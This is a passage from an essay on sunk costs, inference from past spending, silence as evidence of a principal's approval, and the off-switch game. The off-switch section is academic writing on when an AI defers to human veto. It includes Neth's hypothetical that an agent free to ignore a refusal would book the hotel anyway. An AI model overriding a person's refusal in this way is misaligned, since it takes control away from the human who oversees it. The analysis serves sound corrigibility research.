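A defender of the standard theory might say that being a promise-keeper is an asset, which the man would lose by breaking his word. Bass suspects a trick, because this redescribes a fact about the past as a present possession. If the argument works for promises, it also works for the couple on the way to the resort, who can say they value being people who honour sunk costs. He concludes that the standard theory is incomplete. The alternatives are to accept both practices, to give up both unless they have some other justification, or to find a difference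 between them that the theory can recognise, though he thinks finding one is very unlikely.

The two cases differ in a way that lies outside the theory. A promise gives another person a claim, so the man owed something to his dying friend, whereas the couple owe nothing to their $100. Bass's argument is therefore a strong objection to the idea that only preferences, assets and expectations matter, but it gives much less support to honouring sunk costs.

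### What the bygones principle still forbids

Nearly all of these defences include some history in the description of the outcomes, which standard decision theory allows. Kauppinen points out that someone can coherently prefer the better band to the worse one, but also prefer seeing the worse band with a ticket they have already bought to seeing the better one and wasting that ticket. If they held a ticket for the worse band and went to see the better one, they would be acting against their own preferences.

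Callahan (2013) argues in *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs* that if an apparent concern with sunk costs can always be redescribed as a concern with the future, the doctrine that one should ignore sunk costs stops being advice, because nobody could fail to follow it. Doody uses the same point to argue that honouring sunk costs is not a fallacy. If honouring sunk costs means being moved by the bare fact of having paid, probably nobody does it, and if it covers familiar cases, such as going to the opera because one has bought a ticket, it is common but often reasonable.

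The principle still applies to anyone who does not care about the history. Doody accepts that honouring sunk costs is irrational for a person whose main aim is to make as much money as possible. Anyone who wants to condemn it in other cases has to say which preferences are reasonable. Kauppinen follows the philosopher John Broome, who holds that it is irrational to prefer one thing to another unless they differ in some good or bad respect. On this view, it would be irrational to go to see the worse band if using the ticket does you no good, but Jerry could still choose the job that redeems his past.

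Consistency sets another limit, because a person who minds waste should take it into account before he spends the money. Suppose that a $100 opera ticket gives a man a 70% chance of an evening worth $150 to him. Otherwise he will be tired, and going will be $20 worse for him than staying in. If he does not mind waste, he will stay in when he is tired, and the ticket is worth 0.7 × 150 − 100 = $5 more than it costs. But if wasting a ticket would bother him as much as losing $30, he will go even when he is tired. Then 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 20 − 100 = −1, so the ticket is worth $1 less than it costs and he should not buy it. If he buys it for the expected $5 and then goes when he is tired to avoid the waste, he is counting the waste only after it is too late to avoid the risk of it.

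When someone acts for a principal, only the principal's preferences count. The software contractor may badly want his twenty weeks of work to be useful, but if the wholesaler just wants value for money, the contractor's wish is no reason to spend the wholesaler's last $40,000. If the wholesaler would also hate to see the first $60,000 wasted, the contractor should take that into account.

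## When is past spending evidence about what lies ahead?

A contractor who gives no weight to waste may still want to know what a project has cost. People rarely agree to a large expense unless they expect a good return, so a high cost may be evidence that whoever approved it had good reasons. It may also be evidence that the work is harder than expected. The bygones principle allows both inferences, though the first favors continuing the project and the second favors stopping. In some cases the cost supports neither inference.

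### A remembered cost and a forgotten value

*Mnemonomics* (2011), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely, studies this problem through an investor who forgets. Her project has two stages. In the first, she sees a forecast X of the finished project's value and the cost c₁ of starting it, and decides whether to start. In the second, she learns the cost c₂ of finishing and decides whether to finish. Her payoff is X − c₁ − c₂ if she finishes and −c₁ if she stops.

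If she remembers X, she should finish whenever c₂ is no more than X, whatever she paid to start. She can't learn anything about X from the starting cost, because she already knows X.

Now suppose that she remembers what she paid but has forgotten the forecast. In the version that Baliga and Ely used for an experiment, X is 7 or 12, c₁ is 1 or 6, and c₂ is 1 or 10. The two values of each are equally likely, and the three amounts are independent. She should start every project except one that is worth 7 and costs 6 to start, which would break even if finishing cost 1 and lose money if it cost 10. If she later finds a record that she paid 6, she can tell that the project is worth 12 and should pay 10 to finish it. If she finds that she paid 1, she learns nothing about the project's worth, because she would have started at that price either way. The project is then worth 9.5 on average, so she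 should not pay 10.

She therefore finishes after paying 6 and stops after paying 1. She gives no weight to the money itself and uses the amount she paid only to recover something she once knew, but her behavior looks like the Concorde effect, the tendency to complete a project more readily the more one has spent on it.

When values and costs can take any size, the two stages depend on each other. How good a forecast she needs before starting depends on how likely she is to finish, and how much she will pay to finish depends on which projects she would have started. Let X̄ be the lowest forecast at which she starts, c̄₂ the highest finishing cost she accepts, and F(c̄₂) the probability that the finishing cost turns out to be acceptable. Then

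X̄ = c₁ ÷ F(c̄₂) + E(c₂ | c₂ ≤ c̄₂)

c̄₂ = E(X | X ≥ X̄).

In the first equation, the value of a project that is only just worth starting equals the average finishing cost she would accept, plus the starting cost divided by the chance that she will finish. In the second, the most she will pay to finish equals the average value of the projects she would have started.

Suppose that forecasts and finishing costs are spread evenly between 0 and 20. If starting costs 1, she starts projects worth at least 8.5. These are worth 14.3 on average, so she pays up to that much to finish. If starting costs 4, she starts only projects worth at least 13.1 and pays up to 16.6 to finish. For a project worth 15, her chance of finishing is 71% after paying 1 and 83% after paying 4. With a perfect memory, it would be 75% in both cases. Baliga and Ely prove that if the starting cost is unrelated to the project's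 value, a higher starting cost always makes completion more likely.

The reasons for a past choice can be lost when someone new takes over, not only when the original decision-maker forgets them. When Lou Gerstner took over IBM in 1993, he continued a restructuring plan that his predecessor, John Akers, had begun two years earlier. Baliga and Ely suggest that Akers had chosen the plan using information that was lost by the time Gerstner arrived, so the plan's existence was a reason to think well of it.

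The software contractor is in a similar position. He doesn't know what working software is worth to the wholesaler, but he knows that the wholesaler set aside $100,000 for it. If the wholesaler cared only about value for money, he must have thought that working software was worth more than $100,000. An even chance of success is then worth more than $50,000, so the contractor should spend the remaining $40,000. This assumes that the wholesaler judged the value well and that nothing has reduced it since.

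The inference also depends on what the spender knew about the cost when he agreed to it. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022) point out in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* that an unexpected rise in cost after a decision is not evidence of the information behind it. Suppose the wholesaler had approved a budget of $20,000 and the bill had then gradually risen to $60,000. The contractor could infer only that the wholesaler valued the software at more than $20,000, leaving aside what his silence about the rising bill might show.

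### When a high cost is a bad sign

A project that is expensive to start may also be expensive to run. A high starting cost then suggests that later profits will be lower, but also that the original forecast was good. If the first effect is stronger, the investor should be less willing to finish a project that cost more to start. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect, after the accounting practice of spreading past and fixed costs over the units a firm sells. They cite surveys in which most US firms set prices roughly this way, which can make prices too high and sales too low.

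Either effect can be the stronger one. In one of their examples, the finishing cost averages 1 and the value of a project averages 1/c₁, so projects that cost more to start are usually worth less. Solving their equations for this case gives the most the investor will pay to finish: about 6.2 if starting cost 0.2, 2.9 if it cost 1, and 5.2 if it cost 4. The limit falls at first because, when starting costs are low, a small increase sharply lowers the average value of a project. It later rises because, when starting costs are high, the average is so low that only an exceptional forecast could have justified starting.

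Failure during a project can also be informative. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers asked petroleum geologists in 1990 whether to continue exploring after one to four dry wells. According to Baliga and Ely, the geologists were less willing to continue after more dry wells. They may simply have been learning that the field was less likely to contain oil. If half of all fields contain no oil, and each well in the other half has a 40% chance of striking it, the first well has a 20% chance of success. That chance falls to 15% after one dry well and to less than 5% after four.

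McAfee, Mialon and Mialon analyse a case in which failure is encouraging. As Baliga and Ely summarise it, a large investment that has not completed the project shows that the remaining cost is low. This assumes a rising hazard rate, which means that the chance of the next instalment completing the project increases with each one that fails to. If you know that your key is in one of five drawers, the chance of finding it in the first drawer you open is 20%. After four empty drawers, the chance of finding it in the last is 100%, so it would be foolish to give up.

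The contractor therefore has to ask why the software keeps failing its tests. If he is working through a fixed list of faults, each repair leaves fewer faults, as in the search for the key. If the design may be unsuited to the wholesaler's orders, each failed test makes that more likely, as with the dry wells. Having spent $60,000 would be evidence for continuing in the first case and for stopping in the second.

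### An experiment with forgetful investors

Baliga and Ely tested their theory on 100 MBA students, who each played 20 rounds with the numbers given above. For each project, a computer drew two values, each 7 or 12, and showed the student which was real. The students made all their starting decisions before any finishing decisions. When they came back to a project, the screen showed the starting cost and the two values, but not which value was real. If both values were 12, the student still knew what the project was worth. If one was 7 and the other 12, the student would have had to remember which was real, which was hard across 20 projects. The experimenters paid 20 of the students according to their results.

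Almost everyone finished when finishing cost 1. The table gives the results when it cost 10.

| What the screen showed | Finished after paying 1 | Finished after paying 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Project is worth 12 | 118 of 131 (90%) | 46 of 80 (58%) |
| Project is worth 7 or 12 | 71 of 210 (34%) | 40 of 94 (43%) |

Students who knew that a project was worth 12 should always have paid 10 to finish it, but they finished 33 percentage points less often if they had paid 6 to start. Some may have stopped because finishing would leave them with a total loss of 4 (12 − 6 − 10), though the screen showed that stopping would leave them with a loss of 6.

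When students did not know the value, the difference reversed, and they finished 9 points more often after paying 6. This difference alone is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). But the change between the two conditions, from 33 points less often to 9 points more often, is 41 points with a standard error of 9, which is much larger than chance would readily explain.

Baliga and Ely also looked separately at students who always finished the project when they knew it was worth 12. When these students did not know the value, they finished 25 of 78 projects (32%) after paying 1 and 21 of 44 (48%) after paying 6. Of the 21 who faced both starting costs, nine finished more often after the higher one, two finished less often, and ten finished equally often.

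The results only partly support the theory. It predicts that students who couldn't remember the value would finish nearly every project that had cost 6 to start, but they finished fewer than half. It also predicts no bias when people know the value, but the largest bias appeared in that case. Baliga and Ely suggest that people follow rules of thumb that suit the situations they usually meet. If a high early cost usually means that a project is over budget, people may become wary of such projects even when they can learn nothing from the cost. Baliga and Ely say that testing this idea would take further experiments.

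Other laboratory studies show that the Concorde effect can be fragile. In one that Baliga and Ely describe, Chip Heath let people buy into the same bet repeatedly until it paid off. People often quit once their losses equaled the prize, though the next attempt was as good a bet as the first. In another, past costs had almost no effect when the experimenters made it obvious that the costs were sunk.

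### Ski trips, aeroplanes and theatre tickets

The best-known evidence for the Concorde effect comes from Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin, then found that both were on the same weekend. In the scenario, the students could not return or resell either ticket and expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Even so, 33 of the 61 chose Michigan.

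A higher price is often a sign of a better trip, but here the question already said which trip would be more enjoyable, so the price should have added no information. Some students may have doubted the expectations they were asked to imagine and trusted the price instead, which is less clearly a mistake. Nothing was at stake for them, so the result is weak evidence of what people do with their own money.

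In another question, Arkes and Blumer described an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the funds on finishing the plane. In another version, the company had spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee suggested using the last $1 million of its research budget to develop one. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

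The students have more evidence in this case. A company that has nearly finished a plane has shown that it can probably build one, and it presumably had some reason to begin. Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success at an average of 41 out of 100 when the project was nearly complete and 34 when it had not begun. Arkes and Blumer call the higher estimate inflated, and say they can't tell whether it leads people to continue or results from their decision to continue. The higher estimate could also be a modest and reasonable inference. But both versions describe the competitor's plane as much better, so the seven-point difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap in decisions.

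Their field study is a cleaner test. They had a university theatre randomly charge the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket either the full price of $15 or a reduced price of $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, the 18 people in the final sample who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, which did not differ significantly.

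As Eyster and colleagues note, these buyers said they wanted a season ticket before they learned of the discount. Those who paid $15 had therefore shown no more interest in the theatre than those who paid $8, and a buyer who remembered the price could not have inferred anything from it. A rule of thumb might still explain the result, since people who are used to choosing what they pay may take a high price as a sign of interest even when the price was random.

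But the effect is uncertain. The differences in the first half of the season are significant only on one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, and the discount had no significant effect over the whole season. Augenblick reports in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* that a later field experiment gave randomly chosen Zambians unexpected discounts on a chemical for purifying drinking water and found no effect on how much they used.

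### When only the keen remain

Past spending can also mislead researchers who study it. An observer who doesn't know X can learn a good deal about it from c₁, although an investor who remembers X learns nothing. People who have spent a lot on something wanted it more, on average, so they tend to persist even if they ignore what they have spent. Baliga and Ely warn that a fully rational investor would seem to show the Concorde effect in any data that measure the project's value imperfectly.

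This may have happened in research on animals. In 2018, Sweis and colleagues reported that humans, mice and rats were all sensitive to sunk costs. Their subjects accepted or refused offers of a reward that would come after a set wait, and could leave at any time. Among subjects with the same time left to wait, those that had already waited longer were more likely to stay until the end.

*Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (Ott, Masset and colleagues, 2021) explains how this pattern can arise without any sensitivity to sunk costs. For example, a mouse might be keen on half of its visits and never leave during those. On the other half it is half-hearted, and has a 50% chance of leaving in each ten seconds that it waits. Out of 80 visits with a ten-second wait, it leaves on 20 and stays on 60, or 75%. Out of 80 visits with a thirty-second wait, all 40 of the keen visits are still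 going on after twenty seconds, but only 10 of the half-hearted ones. During the last ten seconds the mouse leaves on 5 of these 50 visits, so it stays on 90%. It seems more persistent after waiting longer, but only because it has already left on most of the half-hearted visits.

Ott and colleagues simulated a million trials with an agent whose willingness to wait varied between trials and drifted at random during each one. The agent left when its willingness fell below the time remaining, regardless of how long it had already waited. The simulation reproduced the pattern that Sweis and colleagues had taken as a sign of sensitivity to sunk costs. This removes the main reason for thinking that mice are sensitive to sunk costs, though it doesn't prove that they ignore them.

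The same problem affects the largest body of field evidence, which comes from penny auctions. In the auctions Augenblick studied, each bid cost a nonrefundable 75 cents, and a bidder won if nobody else bid before a timer ran out. If people bid sensibly, each bid should be worth about what it costs on average, so the auctioneer's revenue should average about the value of the prize. Yet across 166,000 auctions the average profit margin was over 50%. In more than 2,000 auctions for cash, revenue averaged about twice the prize.

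Bidders' returns got worse as an auction went on, and in the later stages each 75-cent bid brought back only 18 to 24 cents. If bidders simply enjoyed gambling, they should have overpaid by a similar amount throughout. One would expect this decline if people became less willing to quit as their costs mounted, but also if the less enthusiastic bidders dropped out early.

Augenblick therefore compared the same bidders across different auctions. The more they had already spent on an auction, the less likely they were to leave it. A given percentage increase in their own sunk costs had 50% to 95% as much effect as the same percentage increase in the prize's value. Their spending in other recent auctions made very little difference. Comparing bidders with themselves removes lasting differences between people, but a bidder may still be keener on some days than on others. The effect of sunk costs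 shrank with experience, almost to zero among the most experienced bidders, which suggests that at least part of it was a mistake people could learn to avoid. Their earlier bids also seem unlikely to have told them anything about the prize.

### Justifying a past choice

People may also think more highly of a project because they want their decision to start it to have been right. Eyster and colleagues build a theory on this wish. Their agent makes one choice, learns something new, and makes a second. In the second choice, he also picks a rationale, meaning a set of preferences that a person could plausibly have. He maximises

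(1 − γ)u + γ(v − v*),

where u is how well things turn out by his real preferences, v is how well they turn out by his rationale, and v* is the best he could have done by that rationale, had he known everything he knows now. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he wants to justify himself.

Their example is Bob, who has paid $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away. The game is worth $180 to him, but on the day there is a snowstorm, and driving through it is as bad as losing $200. By his real preferences, going leaves him at 180 − 200 − 100 = −120 and staying home leaves him at −100, so he should stay. But then he must admit that he should never have bought the ticket. If he goes, he can tell himself that the game is worth $300 or more, which would justify both buying the ticket and driving through the snow. Going is therefore worth −120(1 − γ) to him and staying is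 worth −100, so he goes if γ is more than 1/6.

Bob can't tell such a story if he spent the $100 on a financial option that would lose him another $20 if he used it. Nobody can plausibly prefer losing $120 to losing $100, so he lets the option lapse. He also doesn't drive through the snow if someone gave him the ticket and he lost $100 on an unexpectedly high utility bill, because he then has no choice to justify. A simple hatred of waste would not easily explain why Bob uses the ticket but not the option.

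Two earlier models take related approaches. In Eyster's 2002 model of a taste for consistency, a person regrets a choice only by comparison with alternatives that fit what he does next. If Bob goes to the game, he doesn't regret buying the ticket, because not buying it wouldn't fit with going. In Sarah Ridout's 2020 model, people have preferences they can't admit to, and choose only what they could defend by some acceptable preference. Eyster and colleagues point out that these people are hiding a motive and have no wish to make past mistakes look better.

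A person who infers that a project is good and one who persuades himself that it is good can behave the same way. To tell them apart, researchers can look at costs that changed after the decision, because these carry no information about the decision but may still need justifying. They can also look at whether the person deciding now made the original choice. Eyster and colleagues report that Guenzel (2021) did both in a study of company takeovers. When the cost of a takeover rose unexpectedly after the decision, the company became less willing to sell the business it had bought. The effect was much smaller if the chief executive who had led the takeover had stepped down. In a laboratory experiment by Martens and Orzen (2021), sunk costs had a considerably larger effect on people who had made the first investment themselves.

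These results fit justification better than memory as an explanation. A new chief executive usually knows less about why the company made a purchase, so she should rely more on what it was willing to pay. But she has no reason to rely on a price rise that nobody foresaw, or any mistake of her own to defend. The results don't show that inference from past costs is rare, because they come from cases where those costs gave little information.

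### Tests on language models

Since 2025, several studies have tested whether AI language models respond to sunk costs, with conflicting results. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test of whether managers keep funding their own failures. The model put $10 million into one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done, and then split another $20 million between the two. It gave a failing division $4.65 million on average if it had made the first investment itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. People in the original experiment, by contrast, spent most on failures they were responsible for. When the model acted as an adviser, it did not support an executive's plan to put more money into a failing division in any of 500 trials.

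The results were very different when two copies of the model discussed the decision. Barkett and colleagues report that pairs of equals stuck with the failing division in 249 of 251 trials, while pairs in which one had the final say did so in 115 of 249. These figures call for some caution because the average allocations reported for the two groups do not match the overall average. In a last study, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, and it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the executive also owned stock options tied to the division, which gave him a present financial interest in it, and he was worried about a divorce and college fees. The study had no comparison group without these pressures, so its result is weak evidence about sunk costs.

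*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found almost no sunk cost effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The model decided whether to continue a project, with or without a sentence in the prompt about earlier investment. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the effect, whether the scenario was familiar or invented, and what personality the model was to adopt. The sentence about investment made no difference in nine of the twelve combinations and changed the rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in the other three. The comparable human figure is about 35 points. Bose also cites a 2026 study of eight models that found weak or negligible effects.

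By contrast, Malberg and colleagues found in 2024 that models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, according to *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The experiments in *CogBias* can't settle whether models do this, because they combine sunk cost with 29 other biases in a single score.

Two further studies had models act over many steps. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that search a collection of documents for answers. Each model received a ready-made record of earlier searches, which had either led to dead ends or turned up neutral material. Eight of nine models changed strategy significantly less often after the dead ends. The drop was largest for a Qwen model and ranged from 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for the other seven. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed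 Learning Task* (2026), models played a game in which they collected sea creatures to fill as many nets as possible. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted with their goals about as much as people do, while other models were much more or much less persistent.

The studies used different models, which may explain some of the disagreement, but their tasks also differed. Bose's prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so the earlier investment added no information and the right response was to ignore it. The search agents had to judge the prospects from a record of what they had apparently done. A run of failed searches usually counts against a strategy, though it could be encouraging if few documents remained to be searched. The agents may have been giving weight to past effort or continuing a pattern in the record.

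None of these studies varied how much a past cost could reveal about a project's value. A test based on Baliga and Ely's design could give a model the price a buyer paid to start a project, but not what the project was worth. In some trials the buyer would have known the price beforehand, and in others it would have changed by accident after the purchase. A model that reasoned well would be more willing to finish the project after a high price in the first kind of trial, and would ignore the price in the second.

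## What can an agent infer from what its principal did not do?

The $100,000 budget suggests that the wholesaler once thought the software was worth the money, but the contractor needs to know whether he still does. The contractor can treat the wholesaler's silence about the weekly reports like any other observation, by estimating how often a client who approves of continuing the project would stay silent and how often one who disapproves would.

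Suppose the contractor starts with a 50% probability that the client approves, and that an approving client stays silent 95% of the time. If a disapproving client would stay silent only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5, and silence raises the probability of approval to about 90%. If a disapproving client would stay silent 60% of the time, the ratio is about 1.6, and silence raises the probability only to about 61%. If the client never saw the reports, he would be equally likely to stay silent whether or not he approved of the project, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

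These differences can change what the contractor should do. Suppose working software is worth $110,000 to a client who approves, but only $30,000 to one whose business has changed. With an even chance of success and $40,000 still to spend, finishing gains an average of $15,000 for the approving client and loses an average of $25,000 for the other. The contractor should therefore go on only if the probability of approval is above 62.5%. At a probability of about 0.90, finishing gains about $11,200. At about 0.61 it loses about $500, and at 0.5 it loses $5,000.

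An approving client is equally likely to stay silent in the first two calculations, so the contractor can't rely only on the fact that a happy client would have said nothing. He also has to ask what an unhappy client would have done. In some relationships, silence is evidence of disapproval. If approving clients usually reply "thanks, carry on" and stay silent only 30% of the time, while disapproving clients stay silent 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.5 and silence lowers the probability of approval from a half to a third.

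### When silence is informative

Before a disapproving client objects, several things have to happen. He has to know what is going on, he has to be able to object, and objecting has to be cheap enough to be worth the trouble. Then he has to actually do it. Let k be the probability that he knows, a the probability that he can object if he knows, c the probability that objecting is then cheap enough, and w the probability that he then objects. The probability that a disapproving client stays silent is

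1 − k × a × c × w.

If each of the four probabilities is 90%, their product is about 66%, so a disapproving client stays silent about 34% of the time. Silence then raises the probability of approval from 0.5 to only 0.73. For a disapproving client to stay silent just 10% of the time, each of the four would have to be about 97%. If any of them is zero, a disapproving client never objects, and his silence is no evidence that he approves.

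The wholesaler could not have known about the failed tests before the twelfth week, so until then he was silent about a project that seemed to be going well. If a single cause, such as a full inbox, explains why he answered none of the nine reports since then, his silence is much weaker evidence than nine separate observations would be. It is no evidence at all if the contractor described the failures in a way he expected the wholesaler to miss.

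Whether objecting is worth the trouble depends on what is at stake. A disapproving client stands to lose $25,000, so he should be willing to make an awkward phone call. He might not bother to call about an ugly login screen, so his silence is poor evidence that he likes it. Even a client who objects strongly and could easily say so may stay silent. He may assume that the contractor will stop without being told, or he may be one of three managers who each think another has replied.

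### Silence in agency law

Courts face a similar problem when an agent acts without authority and the principal finds out but says nothing. A principal who later assents to the act ratifies it, and is then bound as if he had authorized it from the start. The leading American statement of what the principal must know is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Owings v. Hull* (1835). The executors of a will had an agent in New Orleans, who sold enslaved people belonging to the estate to Hull. The agent had arranged neither the court order nor the public auction that Louisiana law required. A Louisiana court later declared the sale void, and Hull sued the executors for his money. The trial judge told the jury that the executors were bound if they had known what their agent did and acquiesced in it. The Supreme Court held that ratification binds a principal only if it is made "with a full knowledge of all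 the material facts", so it is invalid if the principal did not know those facts, even if no one had suppressed them.

This is the legal form of the knowledge condition, and it applies to silence as well as words. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* quotes a 1959 ruling that knowledge is equally necessary whether the principal ratifies expressly or by implication. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for federal juries, also requires the principal to have made "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve.

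DeMott, a law professor, writes in *Ratification* that a principal who knows all the material facts and stays silent has not yet shown consent. A court may infer consent if the principal keeps the benefit of what the agent did, or if past dealings give the other party good reason to take silence as consent. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, for which DeMott was the Reporter, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, such as a deal in which the agent profits at the principal's expense. But the consent generally counts only if the agent disclosed every material fact that he knew or should have known.

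In *ING Re v R&V Versicherung* (2006), an English judge had to decide whether R&V had ratified a contract by staying silent for eight weeks. ING Re had bought reinsurance from an agent who claimed to act for R&V. By 12 March 2003, R&V's managers knew about the contract and knew that ING Re was due to pay at the end of the month. They asked the agent for documents but told ING Re nothing until 8 May, by which time ING Re had made two large payments. The judge accepted that R&V knew enough to ratify the contract and that inactivity can sometimes amount to ratification. But he would infer assent from silence only if it was "the only reasonable conclusion", and R&V might have been unsure of its position. An undecided principal is also likely to stay silent, which makes silence weaker evidence of assent.

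Other courts have been more willing to bind a principal who stayed silent. In *Bray & Brother v. Gunn* (Georgia, 1874), Judge McCay considered an agent who had disobeyed instructions in good faith and promptly told the principals. He said that a principal who disapproves must then reject the act at the earliest opportunity, and that silence counts as ratification. The agent had accepted payment in funds issued by Kimball, and the judge thought the jury could treat the principals' complaint as an afterthought, made because Kimball had since failed financially.

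DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option, because a principal who can wait may keep quiet until he sees whether the deal turns out well. That is a good reason to make silence binding, since a principal who waits then risks being bound to a bad deal. The rule also makes silence better evidence of approval, because a principal who knows about it and disapproves is more likely to speak up.

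Courts set a higher standard than the contractor needs. A judge who finds ratification makes the principal pay for something he never authorized, so it makes sense for the judge to require more than a likely guess about what the principal wanted. The contractor already has authority to spend the budget and, with the sums above, needs only a 62.5% probability of approval.

### The off-switch game

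The contractor could also ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent that wants to serve someone should give that person the chance to say no. In the model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, and only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, which gives the human U, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch.

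Stuart Russell, one of the model's designers, illustrates it with an assistant called Rob, who is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel and waits, Alice will veto it if its value to her is negative. There is a 40% chance of that. If she does not veto it, its value is between 0 and 60 and averages 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 on average.

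When Alice does not veto Rob's plan, his estimate of the hotel's value rises from 10 to 30. Her silence is such strong evidence because every condition from the contractor's case holds in the model: Alice knows what Rob plans to do and what it is worth to her, she can stop it without any loss, and she always does so when she should.

One can also see why waiting pays. Booking at once collects the good outcomes, worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, along with the bad ones, which cost 0.4 × 20 = 8. Waiting keeps the 18 and avoids the 8. Doing nothing also avoids the 8 but gives up the 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human chooses rationally, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is the smaller of these amounts:

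min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }.

For Rob this is 8, the difference between 18 and 10. Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm.

The result holds only if the human's choice is linked to U. If Alice decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only half of 10, and Rob should book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, since whether she pressed it would be very little evidence of how well the car was driving.

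The contractor can use the same arithmetic. Even after silence has raised the probability of approval to 0.90, continuing without asking is worth about $11,200, while getting a correct answer first is worth 0.905 × $15,000, or about $13,600. So he should ask if asking costs less than about $2,400.

### When people fail to object

People make mistakes, and they make more of them when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a human who lets the action go ahead with probability

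1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, Alice fails to veto a hotel worth −5 to her about 38% of the time, but fails to veto one worth −40 only about 2% of the time. Her silence is therefore good evidence that the hotel is not dreadful and much weaker evidence that she will like it.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for human errors that do not follow this curve. Only two facts about the human matter, how often she lets a good action through and how often she stops a bad one. These two rates also determine the likelihood ratio of her silence. Suppose that Alice lets 95% of good hotels through and fails to stop 10% of bad ones, like the more outspoken of the clients above. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 18 − 0.10 × 8 = 16.3. If she fails to stop 60% of bad hotels, waiting is worth 12.3, which is still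 more than booking at once. If she never reads Rob's messages and so lets 95% of all hotels through, waiting is worth 9.5, and Rob should book at once.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even small error rates undermine the claim that uncertain agents will always defer. Suppose Rob thinks that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and waiting for a reliable answer is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether she wants the hotel or not. Waiting is then worth

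0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2%.

Neth adds that deferring to someone is different from learning from her. If ε is 2% and Alice says no, there is still a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. Booking it is worth 45 on average if she does and −5 if she doesn't, so its expected value is about 2.8. If Rob were free to ignore her answer, he would therefore take Alice's refusal into account and book anyway.

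These numbers are unusually unfavourable to waiting, because Rob is already 90% sure and a bad hotel does little harm. With Russell's original range of −40 to 60, waiting is worth 18 − 26ε and remains the better choice until Alice is wrong about 31% of the time. But Neth can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident, which is enough to refute a guarantee that Rob will defer. Whether he defers therefore depends on what he believed beforehand, and giving an agent sensible starting beliefs about people's preferences may be as hard as writing those preferences down directly.

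Neth also objects that the agent may not value learning at all. In 1967 Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but he assumed an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by conditioning. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may prefer not to look, since the evidence might mislead it. An agent may also prefer not to look if it suspects it will draw the wrong conclusion from what it sees. Exact conditioning takes too much computation for any real machine to do in every case, so a well-informed AI system would have some reason to suspect this. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because a slight doubt about one's own reasoning rarely outweighs the benefit of a useful answer.

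Deferring can also fail when everyone reasons perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the agent knows. In one example, an assistant knows whether some code was written for an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system her computer runs. Running the old code on the wrong system does little harm, but the new code can crash the computer. The best plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and to ask before running new code. The human can then infer from the question that the code is new, which she could not do if the assistant always asked.

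If either the human or the assistant knows everything the other knows, that one can safely decide alone. When each knows something the other doesn't, Garber and colleagues find that giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less often. The contractor and the wholesaler are in this position, since the contractor knows the state of the code and the wholesaler knows what it is worth. The wholesaler's silence reflects only what he learned from the reports. If the contractor found a fatal flaw on Thursday and has not yet reported it, he cannot infer from twenty weeks of silence whether the wholesaler would accept it.

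### The options a person passed up

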